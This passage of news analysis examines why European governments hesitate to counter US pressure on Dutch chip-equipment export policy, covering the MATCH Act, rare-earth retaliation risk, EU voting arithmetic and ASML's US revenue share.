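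European governments probably hold back mainly because countermeasures would burden them unequally. Measures against China would expose every EU member to retaliation over rare earths, including countries with no chip industry. When they consider measures against the United States, European governments also have to weigh their reliance on American weapons, intelligence and support for Ukraine.

The MATCH Act could arguably qualify as coercion, because it threatens ASML's trade in order to change Dutch export policy. Washington would answer that it is regulating its own technology for security reasons. Xinhua reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch. The six countries have about 45% of the EU's population and would need at least nine more governments to win a vote. Supporting a Dutch complaint is also much easier than voting for a trade dispute with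 Washington. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, instead offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

The EU's strongest countermeasure would be to withhold ASML's machines from American chipmakers. But ASML earned roughly 16% of its 2025 revenue in the United States, according to CSIS, so the Dutch would be giving up ASML's American sales to protect its sales in China.
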